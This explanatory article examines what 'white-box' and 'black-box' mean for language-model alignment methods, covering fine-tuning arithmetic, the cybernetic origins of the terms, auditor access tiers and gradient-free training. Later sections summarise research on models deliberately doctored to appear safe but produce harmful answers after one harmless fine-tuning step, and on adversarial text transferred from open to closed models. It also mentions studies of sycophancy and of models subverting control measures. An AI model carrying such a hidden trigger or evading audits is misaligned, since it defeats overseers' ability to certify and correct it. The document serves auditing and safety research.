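# What makes an alignment method white-box or black-box

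## What a language model exposes, and where the two terms come from

White-box and black-box describe methods of aligning language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An alignment method changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend, or checks whether it does. Roughly, a white-box method works with what is inside the model, while a black-box method works with the text that goes in and comes out.

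Sources disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning is white-box or black-box. It trains an already trained model further on examples of the answers its developers want, and can change all of the model's parameters (the numbers it stores). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists it as a black-box method, along with prompting and the filtering of inputs and outputs, because these methods "neither inspect nor manipulate model activations". Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, puts the labs' main training methods under "Black-box safety" in its 2025 review, and guesses that more than 500 full-time staff work on them. *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods* (Nakajima, Kim and colleagues) instead defines white-box tuning as tuning that updates a model's parameters, with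 ordinary fine-tuning as the standard case.

These researchers seem to agree about what happens during fine-tuning. They disagree about which part of it the label should describe, so this section describes the procedure first.

### One step of fine-tuning

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model computes. A mid-sized model has several billion of them, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its *activations*, or internal representations, are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they change with every word. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

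Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that gives in too easily. It recommends a hospital to a patient who has fainted, but when the patient insists that the cause was only stress, it agrees. Suppose a developer wants to train the chatbot to stop doing this, and writes an example in which the reply to the patient begins with "No".

The step starts with the forward pass. The software feeds the conversation through the model layer by layer, multiplying activations by weights, and keeps the activations in memory because it will need them again. The pass produces output probabilities, such as 0.2 for "No" and 0.5 for "You", the start of "You're right". The developer has seen the example but doesn't see the computation or the probabilities it produces.

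Next the software computes the *loss*, a single number for how far the model is from the wanted answer. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a paper on training small models to report on their own internal states, writes as

L = −log p(correct token | prompt).

With a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and with 0.9 it is 0.11. The software averages the loss over all the tokens of the reply and over many examples. People watch this average, plotted as a curve that should fall.

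Then comes the backward pass, which produces the *gradient*: the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The software starts from the output and applies the chain rule of calculus back through the layers. For the score behind each candidate token the rate is simple. It is the token's probability, less one if the token is the correct one, so −0.8 for "No" and +0.5 for "You". For a weight further back, take a layer that multiplies its incoming activations h by a matrix W. If δ is the list of rates that has arrived at the layer's output, then

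∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ hⱼ.

So a weight that carries an activation of 2.0 into the score for "No" has a rate of −0.8 × 2.0 = −1.6, the backward signal times the activation. Every weight in every such matrix gets its rate this way, so the software reads activations throughout the model at every step. A person typically sees one number from the pass, the overall size of the gradient, which engineers log to catch unstable runs.

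Last is the update. The software moves each weight a little against its rate:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. With η at 0.00001, the weight in the example goes up by 0.000016. (The optimisers that labs use rescale these steps, but they start from the same gradient.) The developer gets back a file of weights the same size as the old one, and finds out what has changed by talking to the model.

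Nothing in this loop depends on what any activation represents. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error signal moves the representation only in directions that locally reduce the error, so two internal features that lower the loss equally well are equally good for training. The chatbot might learn to hold to a sound medical judgement under pressure, or it might learn to say "No" whenever a patient mentions stress, and the loss on this one example would be the same. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) classes fine-tuning as a behavioural method largely because it shapes what the model does without confirming anything about the structure inside.

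Read literally, the definition from Barez and colleagues is wrong about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning software reads activations, and by changing the weights it changes the activations in the next forward pass. The definition works only if "inspect" means examining activations for what they represent and "manipulate" means setting them directly. The survey probably intends those meanings, but they describe a narrower idea than not touching the internals.

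*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) makes the stronger claim that behavioural approaches need no access to model internals and so suit closed-source models. This is right for prompting and output filtering. For training, it is true only for the customer, who can send examples to a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. The provider's machines still hold the weights and run all four stages.

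### Five more methods

Two other kinds of training come up often. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then use the reward model to fine-tune the first model, as *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix fixed and learns a small low-rank addition to it, which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training. Both methods still send a gradient through the model. The disagreement over labels extends to LoRA, which Barez and colleagues classify as black-box and Nakajima and colleagues classify as white-box.

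The remaining three start from activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read some property from them, such as whether a request is harmful. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough classifier could compute the property itself, which would make the result trivial. Training a probe also uses gradients, but only through the probe, and doesn't change the model.

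A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that the software adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour without changing its weights. For the medical chatbot, a researcher would record activations on statements that maintain an assessment and on statements that retract it, average the differences between the two sets, and add the result at one layer while the model writes.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to label these features. Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may be illusory or may not affect what the model does.

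Even methods that work on a model's internals are not classified consistently. The website of the Arb Research review lists its entry on *Inference-time* steering (2025), which covers manipulating a model's internal representations, under black-box safety. It lists its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers steering and probing, under white-box safety.

### Where the words come from

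The black box problem comes from electrical engineering. Ashby (1956) describes the original problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on the science of control and communication in machines and animals. An engineer has to deduce what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltage he likes to its input terminals and observing what he can at its output terminals. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

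Ashby's main conclusion is that the record of such a box's inputs and outputs contains everything anyone can learn from the box, but does not determine its wiring. His example is a circuit that conducts when, and only when, two relays are both on. The circuit could be two contacts in series or any of indefinitely many other networks, a result he credits to Claude Shannon. The same problem arises with the chatbot that says "No" for the wrong reason.

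Ashby also notes that every real system has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs, and that the experimenter has to choose which to use. The same language model is therefore a different box depending on whether a service returns only text or also returns probabilities, and it is different again if the experimenter counts activations as outputs. On Ashby's account, whether something is a black box depends at least as much on the experimenter's situation as on the object.

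Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the field its name. In a footnote to the preface of the second edition (1961), he remarked that the usage of "black box" and "white box" was "not very well determined", and defined them himself. A black box performs a definite operation on its input, but we need not know anything about the structure that performs it. A white box is one we have built to a definite structural plan to secure a relation between input and output chosen beforehand.

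Wiener wanted white boxes to imitate black ones. His procedure feeds the same random noise into an unknown circuit and a set of known circuits, then multiplies the output of each known circuit by the output of the unknown one. The average of each product determines how much of that known circuit to include in a mixture. With suitable feedback, the mixture adjusts itself until it behaves like the black box, though its internal structure may be quite different. It is not obvious whether a language model would count as a white box or a black box in this scheme. Engineers plan its layers, and training then adjusts its coefficients by comparing outputs, which is similar to Wiener's procedure. But nobody specified in detail beforehand how its outputs should depend on its inputs.

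The terms were already spreading between fields by then. In *Building the Black Box*, a history of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, Petrick finds that cyberneticians applied the black box to a range of sciences, and that their understanding of it changed as they did so. Four later uses of the terms are relevant to language models.

Software testers borrowed the terms for two ways of choosing tests. A black-box tester works from the specification and checks that given inputs produce the right outputs. A white-box tester reads the source code and picks inputs that exercise particular paths through it. "White" here means that the tester can see the code. A tester who can see the code can usually understand it, because programmers write code for other programmers to read.

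In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements, "white-box" and "black-box" describe how a model was derived, regardless of whether anyone can inspect its internals. Ashby gives the example of a 40 cm pendulum whose angle is recorded every quarter of a second by an observer who knows no mechanics. The readings are 30°, then 10°, then −24°. But when the pendulum is released from rest at 10°, the next reading is 3°. The angle alone does not determine what comes next, so the observer has to search for the missing variable, angular velocity. This is black-box modelling. An engineer who starts from Newton's laws already has velocity in the equation and can calculate all of these readings from the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. That is a white-box model, one derived from known laws. A grey-box model takes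 its form from the laws and some of its coefficients from the data. A neural network fitted to the pendulum's record would count as black-box even though the engineer trained it and can print out every coefficient.

In computer security, by contrast, "white-box" refers to what an attacker can access. In a white-box attack on a neural network, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, whether or not anybody understands what the weights do. The clearest case is white-box cryptography, where the designer assumes that an attacker can look at the whole running program and tries to keep the secret key hidden by making the program incomprehensible. Evaluators of language models use the terms in much the same sense when they sort access to a model into tiers.

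Statisticians, and the machine-learning researchers who work closest to them, mostly use "white-box model" to mean a model that a person can understand by reading it, such as a short decision tree or a scoring rule with five terms. If a bank fits a large neural network to its own loan records, a statistician will still call the network a black box, even though the bank has every weight.

So a language model on a researcher's own disk is white to a security specialist and black to a statistician, and neither is making a mistake. "White" means accessible in one field and understood in the other. Alignment researchers inherited both senses, and a dispute among them in 2023 over whether neural networks are white boxes turned largely on the difference. Applied to alignment methods, the two senses divide further, into four criteria:

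- By the *access criterion*, a method is white-box if it needs access to weights, activations or gradients, as fine-tuning does.
- By the *optimisation criterion*, a method is white-box if it computes its changes by differentiating through the model, which fine-tuning also does.
- By the *representation criterion*, a method is white-box if it reads or changes activations as such, whereas fine-tuning uses them only on the way to a gradient.
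- By the *interpretability criterion*, a method is white-box if it depends on a correct human-understandable account of something inside the model, and fine-tuning needs no such account.

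## White-box as a level of access

People can check the access criterion without agreeing on how the model works, because it depends only on which of the weights, activations and gradients the developer has provided. A contract between a developer and an outside auditor can list these items, and a regulator can require them. A correct understanding of the model's internals would probably be hard to specify in a contract or regulation.

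METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published such a list when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access to the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The list includes no weights, activations or gradients, so METR's tests were black-box by the access criterion.

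The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access. The lowest combines querying with minimal information about the model, and the highest combines full access to its internals with comprehensive information.

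### Four versions of the tiers

The tiers that most of these proposals build on come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, companies that volunteered for outside audits mostly let the auditors query the model and little else. Casper and colleagues took three tiers from security and software testing and added two of their own:

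- *Black-box* access lets an auditor choose inputs and analyse the outputs.
- *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the model samples its next token.
- *White-box* access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.
- *De facto white-box* access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy its weights.
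- *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

Their example of what deeper access buys is an audit for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, she can collect conversations and look for pandering. With activations, she can also train a probe to tell the two kinds of user apart. If no probe can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations she never tried. (She does have to be confident that her probes were good enough.)

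Three proposals from 2026 use the same terms. Charnock and colleagues' proposal is for tests of dangerous capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of whole AI companies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, cover investigations after something has gone wrong. Their hypothetical example is a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts but not the weights, which they call grey-box access. The company that made the model can check whether someone poisoned its fine-tuning data, so it has white-box access. A regulator who sees only the assistant's behaviour has black-box access.

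The table shows how the four sources classify five kinds of access. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

| | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box with custom data, white-box with a custom loss | Outside-the-box | Not placed (fine-tuning data is white-box) |
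| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | Not placed |
| Activations | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | White-box |
| Chain of thought | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box | Not placed |
| Deployment logs | Not placed (deployment details are outside-the-box) | Not placed (deployment details are on a separate scale) | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |

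Log-probabilities are the only item on which everyone who places it agrees completely. Fine-tuning turns up in three different tiers, even though Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers that place it. (*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors and notes that they do not all endorse every claim.)

The sources are also internally inconsistent in places. Charnock and colleagues follow the 2024 paper in defining white-box access to include the ability to fine-tune, but their detailed list puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function under white-box access. Brundage and colleagues put logs and training data outside the box in their table of access levels, but their glossary lists samples of internal logs under grey-box access and training data under white-box access.

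The forensic scheme differs most. Its grey-box tier contains logs, prompts, document stores and records of the tools an assistant used, but nothing from inside the model. This makes sense for an investigator, who wants to know what evidence she can collect. But it means a firm with "grey-box access" might have some of a model's activations or none, depending on which scheme it is using. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the three categories as "a coarse procedural shorthand".

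METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol gets different labels under different definitions. Charnock and colleagues would class everything OpenAI let METR do with the model as black-box. Under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, access to the chain of thought makes it grey-box, and the "railfree" version may count as outside-the-box, a category that includes models without the usual safety training. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" would therefore leave the two sides room to disagree about what it covered, whereas they could check a list of specific items.

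### What querying cannot settle

There is also a mathematical argument that access matters. It applies to any behaviour an auditor might worry about and doesn't require understanding the model's internals.

A model with only two weights might compute y = w₂ · w₁ · x. A version with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 and a version with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.5 both compute y = 2x, so they give the same answer to every query.

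Now a developer fine-tunes each copy for one step on a single example, in which the answer at x = 1 should be 3. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − 3)², and the learning rate is 0.1. Both copies start with the answer 2, so y − 3 is −1 for both, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 3) · w₂ · x = −w₂

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − 3) · w₁ · x = −w₁.

Each weight therefore goes up by 0.1 times the *other* weight. In the first copy, the weights become 1.2 and 2.1, and the answer at x = 1 becomes 2.52. In the second, they become 4.05 and 0.9, and the answer becomes 3.645. The first copy has moved about halfway to the target, and the second has overshot it.

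The reason is visible in the formula for the new answer:

(w₁ + 0.1w₂)(w₂ + 0.1w₁) = 1.01 · w₁w₂ + 0.1 · (w₁² + w₂²).

An auditor can learn the product w₁w₂ from queries, and it is 2 for both copies. Queries can't determine the sum of the squared weights, which is 5 for the first copy and 16.25 for the second, and which could be any number from 4 upwards. With weights of 10 and 0.2, the answer after one step would be about 12. If answers above 3.5 were dangerous, an auditor who could only query the original model could not tell whether it was safe to fine-tune, but one who could read the two weights could calculate this by hand, without knowing what either weight represents.

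Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a general version. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output, such as a question about making a bomb and an answer with usable instructions. A model f is aligned in the static sense if f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O. Someone then updates its weights θ with one gradient step on a dataset V:

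θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V).

The model is *robustly* aligned if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, whatever the step size α. The theorem states that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. It holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions, so the data in V can be harmless and unrelated to O.

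The proof extends the two-weight example from numbers to matrices. Bakman and colleagues write part of the network as a product W₂W₁ and insert an invertible matrix A (the number 4 in the example) and its inverse, which gives W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁. The two cancel, so every answer stays the same, but the gradients change. If the network has enough spare hidden units, they can choose A so that one step on V makes the model produce a forbidden answer of their choice. So for any well-behaved model an auditor has queried, there is another with identical answers that fails after one update. The inputs and outputs of Ashby's sealed box also did not determine its wiring, but here the difference in wiring affects the model's answers as soon as someone trains it again.

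A proof that such models exist does not show that anyone will encounter one, so Bakman and colleagues tried to build some. They trained two small language models to behave well at their current weights but badly after one training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. A classifier rated about 95% of the doctored Llama model's responses as safe before the step and about 9% after it, while the ordinary Llama model stayed at about 97%. The trigger was fairly specific, since the doctored model still scored 92% when the step used mathematics problems instead.

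The researchers had to train for this failure deliberately, and they don't claim that it commonly arises in ordinary training. Their doctored language models also lack the exact equivalence in the proof, so a sufficiently thorough set of queries might in principle expose them. The theorem is about certification, so an auditor who has no reason to suspect sabotage can still learn a lot from queries. The theorem also doesn't matter for a model that nobody will ever update.

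It also supports the access criterion less directly than it first appears to. In a two-page summary, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to look at the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update. An auditor can observe behaviour after an update without seeing a single weight, if the provider will fine-tune the model for her and let her query the result. In the two-weight example she would simply read off 2.52 or 3.645. (This only covers the updates she tries, of course.)

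If she also knows the learning rate, she can work out the weights, except for their order and sign, even though the service never shows them to her. From an answer of 3.645, she can calculate that the squares of the weights sum to 16.25. She already knows that their product is 2, so the weights must be 4 and 0.5, or −4 and −0.5, in either order.

Developers worry about similar leaks from large language models, though nobody could do this to one with a single update. Casper and colleagues argue that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from reconstructing a model. Sharing a few weights is probably harmless, but sharing the products of weights and activations may reveal the rest. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from its log-probabilities. So what a developer has handed over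 is a little harder to check than it looks.

### Whose access counts?

Sorting alignment methods by the access criterion makes all gradient-based training that a developer does white-box, including supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and LoRA. This reverses the classifications by Barez and colleagues and by Arb Research. It also makes the criterion of little use inside an AI company. The criterion separates training from prompting and output filtering, but it puts fine-tuning on example answers in the same class as training a model against a probe on its activations.

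Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is harder to classify. The customer uploads a file of examples and can then query the changed model, but never sees its weights, activations or gradients.

Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of running an algorithm on a model's parameters through an interface, but the service's users don't clearly fit any of their tiers. De facto white-box access means being able to run *any* process on the model, and these users can run only one. Yet the 2024 paper's table of techniques rules out fine-tuning for anyone with only grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues seem to fix this problem by splitting fine-tuning access in two: a customer who chooses the data has grey-box access, and one who can also choose the loss function has white-box access.

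The repair works for describing customers' access, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning through an interface is a white-box method. If the provider's access counts, the method is white-box for everyone, including customers who know nothing about the model. If the customer's access counts, the method is black-box when a customer orders the job and white-box when one of the provider's engineers does, even if both use the same examples on the same weights and get the same result.

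The customer's access is clearly what counts in a contract, which governs what the customer may see and do, but it seems a poor basis for sorting methods, because the procedure is the same whatever access the customer has. The access criterion describes a relation between a person and a model, so it gives a stable answer about a method only if someone first specifies whose access is meant. This is one motive for a proposal to replace "white-box" and "black-box" with four separate questions about each method.

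Sometimes the label must also specify the model, because an attack can be white-box for the model used to develop it and black-box for the model it targets. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people without access to either model's internals. The attackers used gradients from an openly available model to find text that broke its safety training, then pasted that text into the closed models, where it often worked too.

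### What evaluators received in late 2026

An auditor can also have white-box access and not use it. If she has the weights but only prompts the model, her audit is black-box. For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their methods as well as their access. Auditors also need time to use their access. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. Few people could learn much from a full set of activations in that time. Researchers have used AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, to study how much internal access helps investigators who do use it.

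Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 show that, in practice, companies and evaluators bargain mostly over outside-the-box access. In September, Anthropic described plans in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) for evaluators to work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see. On October 15, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR such access, with the stated aim of narrowing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

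NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as access to a model's weights, architecture and full activations, so the METR team lacks white-box access by their definition, despite having nearly the same access as staff.

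Anthropic is also developing its own tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. As reported, the tiers differ in access to information and publication rights, with no mention of gradients or activations.

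OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff.

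The four projects are quite different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internals of neural networks, will analyse models while they train. Its project is the most clearly built around white-box methods, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

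Critics thought the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, and they complained mostly about access to people and documents. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

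OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should at least be able to learn what Apollo could and could not see.

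## White-box as optimisation through the model's parameters

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's November 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* uses "white-box" to describe a way of changing a model, whereas auditors use the term to describe what they are allowed to see. The essay argues that the risk of an AI takeover is about 1%, largely because developers can calculate how to change every weight in a neural network, and nobody can do this to a brain.

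*AI is easy to control*, by Pope and Belrose, compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents supply role models, rewards and punishments, which the essay describes as "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside" (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). Pope and Belrose count this as a black-box method, and an unreliable one, since children often do the opposite of what their parents tell them. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could compute the changes to its synapses that would produce the behaviour they wanted. Gradient descent does this for a neural network's weights by repeatedly computing gradients and making small updates.

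Belrose had made the same argument two months earlier in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI development. She worked on interpretability at the time, but her argument doesn't depend on it. In comments on the essay, she calls her interpretability research "icing on the cake" and says running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing and is probably enough for good alignment.

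Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the claim differently and objected that having the weights is a long way from understanding them. Pope replied under Soares's *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* that the point had "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network computes its answers). He meant that white-box optimisation controls systems better than black-box optimisation, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works inside.

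Belrose argues that access alone makes a system white-box only "in a minimal sense". She imagines receiving a terabyte of compiled program, which she could read byte by byte but would struggle to change to do something else. She would have to decompile it and analyse the result, and Rice's theorem limits what any general procedure can prove about a program's behaviour. If she received a trillion neural network weights instead, she could start fine-tuning them, because a network is differentiable and software can compute which small change to each weight would help.

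This reasoning underlies the optimisation criterion. Belrose has also contrasted white-box optimisation with carrot-and-stick incentives and prompt engineering.

Not all of her own examples fit. In the September essay, she calls the brain's innate reward system "a crude form of white box alignment" because it updates neural circuitry directly, using simple learning rules. She doesn't say that it computes a gradient. So there are two tests for a white-box method, and ordinary fine-tuning passes both: it changes the circuitry directly, and a derivative determines the change.

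### Rewards inside a gradient method

Developers also use rewards, but reinforcement learning differs from ordinary rewards and punishments because it uses gradients to update the model's parameters.

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses *policy gradients*. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, divides a standard training step into four parts. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the software then runs a forward pass and a backward pass. Written out, the average reward J and its gradient are

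J(θ) = Σ π(y) · R(y)

∇J = average of R(y) · ∇log π(y),

where θ stands for the weights, π(y) is the probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, and the average is over answers that the model samples. The software differentiates the probability of the answer, but it uses the reward only as a multiplier. R can therefore be anything that returns a number, such as a program that checks sums or a person who presses a thumbs-up button. Even when the score comes from a reward model, which is itself a neural network, the usual software takes the score and doesn't differentiate through it.

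Suppose the medical chatbot from earlier has only two possible replies, to hold to its assessment or to give in. A single weight θ, the logit, sets the probability of holding:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At θ = 0, the probability p of holding is 0.5. A reviewer gives a reward of 1 for holding and 0 for giving in, so the average reward is p, and its exact rate of change with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

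The policy-gradient software can estimate this from samples. When the chatbot holds, the derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.5, and multiplying by the reward of 1 gives 0.5. When it gives in, the reward is 0, so the product is 0. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.25. This calculation requires information about how p depends on θ, but not about how the reviewer decides.

Someone could also find the slope without differentiating anything. At θ = 0.1 the chatbot holds with probability 0.52498, and at θ = −0.1 with probability 0.47502. Dividing the difference by the distance between the two settings gives

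(0.52498 − 0.47502) / 0.2 ≈ 0.2498.

The two methods give nearly the same answer, but they need very different numbers of verdicts from the reviewer. The figure of 0.2498 assumes that the average reward at each setting is known. If the reviewer judges replies one by one, a policy-gradient estimate needs about 25 verdicts to reach a standard error of 0.05. Comparing independent samples at plus and minus 0.1 takes about 10,000, because the two averages are close together. Trying θ at plus and minus 1 instead reduces this to about 80, but the estimate then converges to 0.231.

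Trial and error can be tolerable with one weight, but with seven billion, trying each one up and down would take 14 billion settings to get one gradient. A backward pass computes all seven billion rates of change at once.

Policy-gradient training is white-box with respect to the model and black-box with respect to the reward. A reviewer rewards the behaviour she likes without seeing what changes inside the model, much as a parent does when raising a child. Unlike the parent, she has software that uses her verdict to calculate an adjustment to each weight. These adjustments are precise, but that doesn't ensure that she rewarded the right behaviour.

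### New weights without backpropagation

Several methods change a model's weights without a backward pass. *Zeroth-order* methods use only the value of the loss, and take their name from the fact that they use no derivatives. One of them, MeZO, adapted the idea to language models in 2023. As *AGZO* (2026) describes it, the software draws a random direction u, with one random number for each weight, and runs the model on the same examples with and without a small push in that direction. The estimate of the gradient is

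g = [f(W + μu) − f(W)] / μ · u,

where W is the weights, f is the loss and μ is the size of the push. If the loss falls, the software moves the weights along u, and if it rises, it moves them the other way.

Averaged over many random directions, g is very close to the true gradient, but a single estimate is very noisy. When the d entries of u, one per weight, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of g averages d + 2 times that of the gradient. With billions of weights, almost all of any one step is therefore perpendicular to the gradient.

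*Evolution strategies* try a whole population of random changes before each update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the idea to every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise to each one. They scored the copies on the task and standardised the scores, so that an average copy got 0. Then they updated the weights by

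θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the learning rate, N is the number of copies, and Zᵢ and εᵢ are the score and noise of copy i. The new model is the old one plus a weighted mixture of the noise, with the noise from good copies counting positively and the noise from bad copies negatively. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks, and most researchers assumed that the approach could not scale.

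Their main test was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 10.0% right before training, 32.5% after the best run of GRPO (a common policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt), and 60.5% after evolution strategies. The gradient-free method scored higher on all seven models they tried, even though they tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used one fixed set for evolution strategies.

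Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a much smaller gap between evolution strategies and GRPO with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 75.1% on Countdown after 100 rounds of evolution strategies, against 74.5% with GRPO. They then trained the model on four tasks in a row and checked what else had changed using MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

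| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight change after one task | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Size of weight change after four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights that barely moved, after four tasks | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| MMLU after four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval after four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Most directions in a space of billions of weights hardly affect the task, so in those directions the scores carry no useful information and the noise just accumulates. For T rounds and d weights, their theory predicts a total change of

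√(α² · d · T / N).

They used a learning rate of 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 rounds per task and about 4 billion weights. With these values, the formula gives a change in the weights of length 86.6 after one task and 173.2 after four, almost exactly what they measured. By length, nearly all of the change is therefore what pure noise would have produced, and the useful part is small. The model still learned the tasks about as well. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of trained weights in different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above what they would expect from the two endpoints.

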